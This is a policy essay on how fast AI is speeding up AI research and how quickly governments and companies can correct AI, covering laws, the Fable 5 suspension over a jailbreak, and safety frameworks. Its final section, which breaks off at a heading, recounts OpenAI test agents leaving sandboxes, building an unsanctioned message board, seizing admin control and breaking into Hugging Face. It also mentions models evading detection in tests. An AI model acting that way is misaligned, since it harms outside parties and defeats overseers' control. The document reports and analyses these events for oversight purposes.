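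Figures from inside AI companies also suggest that METR's measure overstates what the models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI in their own work. For 1 September, the extrapolation gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours, while the central estimates are roughly 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The extrapolation is therefore 133 and 177 times as long. Comparing the same models on both sides shrinks the gap to 33 and 41 times. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply.

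Part of the gap arises because Naam uses a standard of 80% reliability, while METR's headline figure uses 50%. At the lower standard, OpenAI's agents look much more capable. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. Their ability varies greatly by type of work, and they fail three-quarters of complex coding tasks related to running trained models. Naam's critics also object that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible for anyone, and that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies. But messy work clearly remains harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch AI's own tasks, and none met the standard for an employee.

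Low reliability matters less in research where results are quick to check. An AI that succeeds in four of ten attempts is very useful to a researcher who can check each result quickly, but it may save no time if checking takes as long as doing the work.

### AI's share in building AI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, is the fullest account by a company of AI doing AI research. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

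Lines of code are a weak measure of progress, because a longer program may be worse than a short one that does the same job. Some of the extra code also goes into work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, which its supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not bring Anthropic's next model four years closer. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks that was too high as well.

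Writing code is also only part of the work. Under Amdahl's law, if a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. If coding is half of an AI researcher's job, making it eight times faster makes the whole job about 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would only double the speed. Anthropic already has this problem, because its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

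Two of Anthropic's other tests are closer to research. In one, Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was, so this result doesn't mean that real training runs would become 52 times faster. The goal was also fixed in advance, and AI does best on tasks of that kind.

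The other test measures how well models choose the next step in an investigation. Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had gone off course, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Models are evidently improving at this, but the test gives little reason to think that they choose better than researchers, because Anthropic had picked moments when people chose badly. In a separate set of 127 moments when people chose well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

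### Is progress already speeding up?

None of these figures directly measures how much faster AI improves as a result. METR tried to estimate this by sending staff to work at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, on an index combining benchmark scores, Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the preceding year and a half. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty.

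For all developers together, METR's figure was only 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others, METR suggests. The choice of models matters as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only public models could argue for a single jump, at the release of Mythos, with steady progress otherwise. Unreleased models make that story hard to maintain. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

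Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Anthropic had also been more cautious in public than in private. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the research speedup from AI below a factor of two. The fuller version that METR read gave a central estimate just below two, but said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

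Factors of two matter here because Anthropic's safety policy refers to them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public could first hear of this when METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later, or about one doubling by METR's own measure of task length.

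OpenAI describes a similar change in its researchers' work but makes a more modest claim about the result. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It expects overall progress to increase more slowly than the amount of code and number of experiments it counts, because research has many other bottlenecks.

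Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but the company's internal index of capability kept rising at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. These statements could both be true if each advance is harder to find than the last, because the company may then need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate.

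### When does growth feed on itself?

Economists have a simple model for this, and many forecasts of a rapid takeoff rely on some version of it. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing power. Let L be the research effort that goes into improving it. The proportional growth rate of A is then:

growth rate = c · L^λ · A^(−β)

The constant c sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is below one if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves. If people do all the research, A can grow steadily only while L grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. If L grows at rate n, the growth rate of A settles at λn/β.

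Now suppose AI does the research, so that L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ is smaller than β, progress slows even though the AI doing the research keeps improving. If the two are equal, the doubling time stays constant. If λ is larger, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

For example, if λ exceeds β by 0.32, each doubling takes 80% as long as the last. If the first takes 4 months, the second takes 3.2 and the third 2.56. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20 months. The table compares this case with a constant doubling time and with doublings that each take 25% longer than the last.

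| Total growth in A | Each doubling takes 80% as long | Constant doubling time | Each doubling takes 25% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 times | 13 months | 20 months | 33 months |
| About 1,000 times | 18 months | 40 months | 11 years |
| About a million times | Just under 20 months | 80 months | 114 years |

After the first doubling, all the cases are at the same level, and someone with noisy data might need several more doublings to tell them apart. By then, the fastest case would leave very little time to act.

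Infinite growth in 20 months is impossible, because software cannot become infinitely efficient and training and testing an AI system take time, however capable the researchers are. If no doubling can take less than a month, A grows as before for about 16 months, by a factor of 128, and then doubles every month. That is still about twelve doublings a year, so the limit would make little practical difference to a legislature.

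Computing power could be a more serious limit, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Replacing L in the formula with √(L·K) adds experimental computing power, K, and treats it as equally important as L. If K stays fixed while L rises with A, growth speeds up only if λ/2 exceeds β. With λ = 0.82 and β = 0.5, the original formula gives the runaway case in the table, but with K fixed, each doubling takes about 6% longer than the last. The forecast therefore depends on how far researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for instance by running smaller or better-chosen experiments. AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. According to Udinmwen, some of OpenAI's researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

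Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, applied this kind of reasoning to METR's finding. AI capabilities depend on software and on the computing power used in training. If both contributed equally to past progress, and computing power keeps growing as before, software must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. With the same experimental computing power, that takes nine times the research labour, because the rate of software progress grows only with the square root of labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that research labour must increase four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required increase may now be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

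If that is right, limits on AI research are already severe, since a tenfold gain in labour has only doubled the speed of progress. But labour could still increase much further. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. It is naive because AI's contribution would have to keep growing just to maintain today's doubled rate, and grow faster to raise it.

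Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse's research group, has studied what could happen once AI can do all of AI research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's estimates of λ/β range from well below one to well above it, with a middle value of about 1.2, so they lean toward acceleration but can't rule out the opposite. They give about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. They acknowledge that these are guesses, and the estimates apply only after full automation, which has not happened yet.

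### The forecasters disagree

Anthropic's Amodei thinks the feedback loop, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI, has begun. In September 2026 he named AI's growing part in this work as his first concern and, as Brinsa recounts, called on the industry to slow down. Mowshowitz thinks full recursive self-improvement could arrive in 2027 and sees no clear bottleneck, but notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

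In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind in November, largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because a computer can check a proof. A promising idea about how to train a model may need weeks of computing before anyone knows whether it works.

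Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated the question on Patel's podcast two weeks later, is much more sceptical. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Even if he is right, there is a one-in-five chance of this within little more than two years, so institutions that often take two years to pass a law would have to start now.

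Recent forecasting errors have mostly been underestimates. Cotra's forecast for 2026 was too low within two months, and Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These errors are some reason to take the faster forecasts seriously. They are weaker evidence for a runaway takeoff, in which AI progress accelerates itself, because forecasters can also underestimate a steady trend.

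### Does society have to move at the speed of the laboratory?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the speed of capabilities is the right thing to measure. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and the slow process of people and organisations adopting those products and changing how they work. Their main historical comparison is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had rearranged their factories and retrained their workers, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because people there demand evidence before they rely on a new tool. They have since stressed that a "normal" technology can still transform society.

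If they are right, alignment as an ongoing process has much more time to work than METR's curve suggests, because people can correct many of a model's failures while only a few organisations use it. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor was not surprised by METR's latest findings on open-ended tasks and welcomed the move to more creative evaluations. Even Anthropic accepts part of the argument. It expects ordinary bottlenecks to set the pace of change for most people even if AI research becomes fully automatic, since more intelligence cannot shorten the wait for an election or for evidence of what a drug does over decades of use.

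The main reply is that the most consequential use of AI may not depend on wider adoption. An AI company can use a new model in its own research before anyone outside knows the model exists, and its staff are unusually keen to use it. Internal deployment of this kind drives the growth model, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that it already has some effect. Companies still face some of the frictions that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, as the queue for code review at Anthropic shows, but one company can reorganize its work much faster than an economy can.

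Some effects of AI also reach people who don't use it. Within weeks of giving selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. Fixing flaws replaced finding them as the slow part of the work. Anyone who ran the affected software needed the fixes, even if they had never used AI.

Slow adoption therefore gives some institutions more time than others. A hospital can correct a diagnostic tool while it is still spreading from ward to ward. A regulator concerned about an unreleased model doesn't get this extra time, and may have to rely on the company to tell it that anything has changed.

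## How fast do institutions act, and can they prepare in advance?

Institutions act at very different speeds. The US government forced an AI model off the market three days after its release, while the European Union took more than five years to give a regulator comparable power. The table lists dated cases, including one from aviation for comparison. Its last column converts each interval into doublings, at one every four months.

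| Case | From | To | Time | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, August 2026 | 63 months | 16 |
| California's SB 53 | Introduction, January 2025 | In force, January 2026 | 12 months | 3 |
| SB 53 and its failed predecessor | Introduction of SB 1047, February 2024 | SB 53 in force, January 2026 | 23 months | 6 |
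| SAFE AI Act (US, pending) | Passage, if it passes | Start of most measures | 18 months | 4.5 |
| White House accord with six AI companies | Accord, September 2026 | Deadline for internal standards, January 2027 | 4 to 5 months | 1 |
| Boeing 737 MAX, grounding | First crash, October 2018 | US grounding, March 2019 | 4.5 months | 1 |
| Boeing 737 MAX, return | US grounding, March 2019 | US clearance to fly, November 2020 | 20 months | 5 |
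| GPT-5.6, delayed rollout | Government request, June 2026 | General release, July 2026 | 2 weeks | 0.1 |
| Fable 5, suspension | Release, 9 June 2026 | Suspension, 12 June 2026 | 3 days | Under 0.1 |
| Fable 5, return | Suspension, 12 June 2026 | Return, 1 July 2026 | 19 days | 0.2 |

### Legislation

The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft regulated AI systems by use, with strict rules for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The member states and the European Parliament added some before agreeing on a text in December 2023. Developers have had to follow those rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. If the length of tasks AI could finish doubled every 196 days, METR's long-run estimate, it grew about 900-fold between the proposal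 and the date enforcement could begin.

The delay did some good, because in 2021 lack of knowledge was a bigger problem than slowness. If the EU had passed the original draft within a year, the law would have largely overlooked the models people now worry about most, and fixing it would have required a new legislative procedure.

California moved faster, though it needed two attempts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He signed its narrower successor, SB 53, a year later, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Although the law took almost two years, it requires these developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

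SB 53 is weaker on models that companies use internally, which outsiders know least about. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the bill would make companies publish risk assessments for these models, which no major developer did at the time. The final law only requires large developers to send summaries of such assessments to a state office. Other legislators can at least copy the law's general design. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same emphasis on published safety frameworks in bills from New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, and in international approaches.

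Congress has been slower. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a bipartisan discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). On 23 July, Obernolte and Franklin introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

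*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were pending in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal deployment.

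The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November and were still asking experts for comments on the text, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Even if Congress had passed it that day, most of it would have started in May 2028, when task length would have grown 23-fold if it kept doubling every four months. A new regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, and the bill partly allows for this by giving the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt a model almost immediately.

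### Two interventions in the summer of 2026

On Tuesday 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a few organisations that defend software against attack. Fable 5 went to the public, with safeguards to keep users from using its hacking abilities. At 5:21 pm that Friday Anthropic received an order under export-control law to cut off all foreign nationals' access to the models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the order covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

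The US government ordered access to Fable 5 suspended before explaining what was wrong. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

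Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to stop the technique. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards, and the government lifted the order on 30 June. If Anthropic's account is right, this was a very fast response to a minor failure, and it left users without the model for nearly three weeks. Anthropic is not neutral, but some outsiders also criticized the order. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

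The government treated OpenAI's next model more gently. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), published on 25 June, reports that two White House offices had asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. An executive order of 2 June had directed agencies to build a framework for vetting models, but Fortune (2026) reports that it did not yet exist. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the general release followed on 9 July.

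According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official insisted that "no such permission is required or granted", since the June order bars mandatory licensing. But Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the system de facto licensing. By mid-October the administration still had not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

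The administration also sought standing commitments from developers. In September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with four commitments but no deadlines. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that a government task force on AI formally adopted its charter in October. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January. But the pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

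### What made the fast cases fast?

The cases only partly support the idea that institutions act quickly when they already have the power to act, the expertise to judge the danger, and a threshold for deciding.

Institutions seem to act faster when they already have the power to do so. The Commerce Department could use existing export controls, and OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o without asking anyone. The government's request about GPT-5.6 had no legal force, but it came less than two weeks after the order against Anthropic, so OpenAI had good reason to take it seriously. But having power doesn't guarantee that an institution will act quickly. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, and by early December it was reportedly still planning to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

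Expertise mattered more for lifting restrictions than for imposing them. CAISI's testing helped clear both models. But if experts had compared Fable 5 with weaker models before the order, they might have recommended a less drastic measure.

Thresholds explain very little about when institutions act. Anthropic observes that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards. GPT-5.6 had not even reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's main set of safety rules. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, it found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one.

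A threshold for grounding aircraft might have led regulators to act sooner on the Boeing 737 MAX. One crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, after flight software had repeatedly pushed its nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the power to ground the type and the expertise to assess it. That winter it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second one crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. China grounded the type the next day, other countries followed, and the FAA did so on 13 March.

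The FAA therefore grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, but four and a half months after the first. The second crash caused so much alarm that no threshold was needed. After the first, officials were free to put off the decision, and a rule requiring them to ground the aircraft if an estimate exceeded a set number could have forced them to make it. Thresholds are most useful when the evidence is worrying but nothing dramatic has happened yet, and these cases matter most if a later failure might be irreversible.

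The fast actions were also simple. Each concerned one product, was reversible, and needed a decision from only a few officials or managers. A legislature, by contrast, has to write general rules and persuade a majority.

Stopping something is also much quicker than fixing it. The United States grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, but the plane carried no passengers during that time, so the slow investigation did little further harm to the public. A quick stop could likewise give people time to correct AI, but stopping one model does not stop the others. If Anthropic's tests are right, anyone who wanted the ability that alarmed the government could get it from rival models throughout the suspension of Fable 5.

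### Deciding before the evidence arrives

Institutions can shorten a correction cycle by completing its slowest step in advance. Suppose people need one month to notice a failure, one to understand it, 20 to decide what to do, and two to act and check the result. The cycle takes 24 months. If AI capability doubles every four months, it doubles six times in that period, growing by a factor of 64. If people make the decision beforehand, the cycle takes four months and capability only doubles.

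OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how trigger commitments work. It sorts model capabilities into three tiers for each of three dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. A model in the second tier for weapons, for example, can meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI sets in advance the test scores that suggest a model may have reached a new tier. If the risk remaining after safeguards is unacceptable, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has reduced that risk.

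Such rules have worked at least once. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the threshold at which the company's policy required stronger protections against help with weapons, so it applied them at launch without waiting for proof. OpenAI reports that it has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not show otherwise. But Anthropic had the protections ready and the launch went ahead, so its decision does not show whether a company would stop for months if its rules required it.

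The rules also leave a lot to judgement. In OpenAI's framework, the company itself makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, including test scores. This helps when a test is misleading, but it also gives a company under commercial pressure room to argue. METR and Anthropic, for example, disagreed over whether Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold.

Loss of control is harder still. A model reaches OpenAI's second tier for this danger if, among other things, it shows that it can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. Testers can measure this by asking a model to try to evade them, but if it hid its ability, they might wrongly place it in the first tier. OpenAI sensibly treats a single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, but that leaves unknown how much more the model can do. The company describes most of its loss-of-control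 tiers as exploratory.

### Developers rewrite their own rules

Companies can change the triggers they set for themselves. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such adjustment and to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. The revision also removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation, a closely related danger, probably because the code of practice under the EU's AI Act includes it. But OpenAI has set no tiers for harmful manipulation and considers monitoring after release a better safeguard than testing beforehand.

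In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its new protections so that it covered fewer of the ways insiders might steal the model. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, but when a company changes a requirement just before having to meet it, outsiders have little reason to rely on its other requirements.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its original policy of 2023 had committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. The third version dropped that unilateral promise. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace, and the world might be less safe as a result. In place of the promise it offered regular risk reports with some outside review, and a public list of safety goals. (A developer can of course stop without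 having promised to, as OpenAI did with some of its training twice in 2026.)

Some revisions strengthened safety commitments. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework and extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. In September 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI attacked outside systems without being asked to, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access to its work.

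Companies made the loosest revisions when they feared losing to competitors, and some of the tighter ones after an incident or alongside new legal duties. A voluntary trigger is therefore least dependable when AI is advancing quickly and a developer would lose its lead by stopping, which is when the process view relies on it most. An outside authority that applied one rule to all developers would remove part of the temptation to loosen it, but its rules would be slower to change even when there were good reasons to change them.

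### Safety cases and licences

A safety case requires a developer to wait until it has made a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. This reverses the usual default, which trigger commitments keep, that a developer may go ahead unless someone finds evidence of danger. Slow review of a safety case delays the launch, but the public is not exposed to the system in the meantime.

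Under its framework, OpenAI similarly documents why a model's remaining risk is acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. When AI changes quickly, a list of such conditions helps people see when to reopen the argument. Fast progress first undermines one of the easiest arguments for safety, which is that a model is not capable enough to do serious harm.

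Safety cases have a mixed record in other industries. Britain began to require them for offshore oil installations in the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft also had a safety case, but one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because everyone assumed an aircraft with such a long record was safe. AI developers who write their own safety cases may reason the same way, especially if earlier models caused no disaster.

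Licensing gives someone outside the company the final decision. In June, Amodei proposed compulsory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block a model, subject to protections against political favouritism. The suspension of Fable 5 shows why a company would want those protections. But a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

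Regulators still need to be able to correct problems after they license a product. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017, and two of the aircraft crashed within two years. A licence for public release also does not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, so the SAFE AI Act's tests before internal deployment are important.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Governments often lack the staff to test AI models themselves. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would therefore rely on independent verification organisations, and Amodei suggests the government could authorise and inspect private evaluators. Such firms might pay experts better than a government can, and several could work at once.

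The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX, and a 2020 congressional investigation found that some of them had failed to pass important information to the agency. An evaluator from a separate firm is more independent than an employee, but perhaps not independent enough if the developer chooses and pays the firm. Under the September accord, the AI companies hire their own auditors.

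Embedded evaluators work inside a company for long periods. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes that every leading developer give a team of outsiders continuing access much like an employee's. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. They can notice a problem during training, whereas an auditor who visits once a year sees a few of the company's models, perhaps after it has moved on to others. In the 24-month example, embedding shortens the first two steps, but it shortens the 20 months of deciding only if the evaluators, or someone they report to, can order a halt.

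Amodei's precedent is bank supervision, in which some regulators place staff inside the banks they oversee. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, shows how this can fail even when supervisors have legal powers. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, found in a review that April that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become as its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021. They had identified many of its problems but had not made the bank fix them fast enough, and 31 of their findings were still open when it failed, after customers withdrew about $42 billion in a single day. Close access had helped the supervisors notice problems, but they were too slow to decide and act while the bank was growing, and critics of the process view worry about this combination.

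The record for AI is short. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and could question the company's account of its own progress, but much of what they learned stayed private, and METR had no power to stop anything. The SAFE AI Act would combine inside access with a government power to block, which neither METR nor the auditors under the accord have.

### Dangers that nobody foresaw

All these tools depend to some degree on people knowing what to look for. A trigger has a measurement, a level that counts as too high, and an action to take. If nobody has thought of a danger, nobody measures it, and no trigger is set off however bad it becomes. Lowering the threshold does not help, because people then act sooner only on dangers they already measure.

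In one small example, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release procedure only after users had complained about GPT-4o. Its framework covers "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A chatbot that encourages thousands of people's delusions, one conversation at a time, might do great harm without causing such an incident.

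Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google likewise began to draft a common scale for jailbreaks only after the Fable 5 episode. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily people could find it. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. This new commitment will probably make the next response faster and less arbitrary if the next problem is another jailbreak.

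Broad powers can cover dangers that nobody listed. Officials used export controls against a jailbreak within days, even though the controls were not designed for that. The emergency power in the SAFE AI Act would apply to any model that poses a "serious and immediate danger", in Representative Jacobs's words, so Congress would not have to name the danger in advance. But a power that broad is easy to misuse, and events in June gave both critics and supporters of Anthropic reason to notice this. Officials also can't use it until they have recognised the danger. A power with a more precise trigger is more predictable, but it covers fewer dangers.

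Embedded evaluators are perhaps the best complement to both. Someone who reads training records and talks to engineers can notice strange behaviour that no test was written to find. They would still need to understand what they saw, and to reach an official who could order a halt before the company moved on to its next model.

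## What did the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026 show about correction in practice?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had told the agents to do this. A team at OpenAI had noticed related behaviour more than six weeks earlier, but the company did not act on it. OpenAI later published a timeline detailed enough to work out how long each step of the correction cycle took.

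### From a missing file to a break-in

The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside. OpenAI writes in its technical report that on 12 May, during a training run, an agent could not get a file it needed, so it left a note in a software service that many sandboxes shared, asking other agents for the file. Other agents began leaving notes too, and the service became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet without permission. An internal team observed both behaviours around that time.

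On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff who responded traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software, and saw that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages. They advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents had taken administrator control of the service the day before the alert, and on 4 July their heavy use crashed it.

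OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July. It took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used and rebuilt the service, then resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Early on 8 July agents reached the internet again by a different route, and later that day they had a new message board. They then found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, and on 11 July they got into the company's production systems.

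| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised message, 12 May | One team notices, about 26 May | 14 days |
| One team notices, about 26 May | First security alert, 27 June | 32 days |
| First security alert, 27 June | Security incident opened, 5 July | 8 days |
| Security incident opened, 5 July | Agents back on the internet, 8 July | 3 days |
| Agents back on the internet, 8 July | Break-in at Hugging Face, 11 July | 3 days |
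| Break-in at Hugging Face, 11 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, 19 July | 8 days |
| Detection, 19 July | Public disclosure, 21 July | 2 days |
| Public disclosure, 21 July | Detailed reports, 26 August | 36 days |

The sequence took 106 days. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and comparing information with Hugging Face.

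### Where the cycle broke

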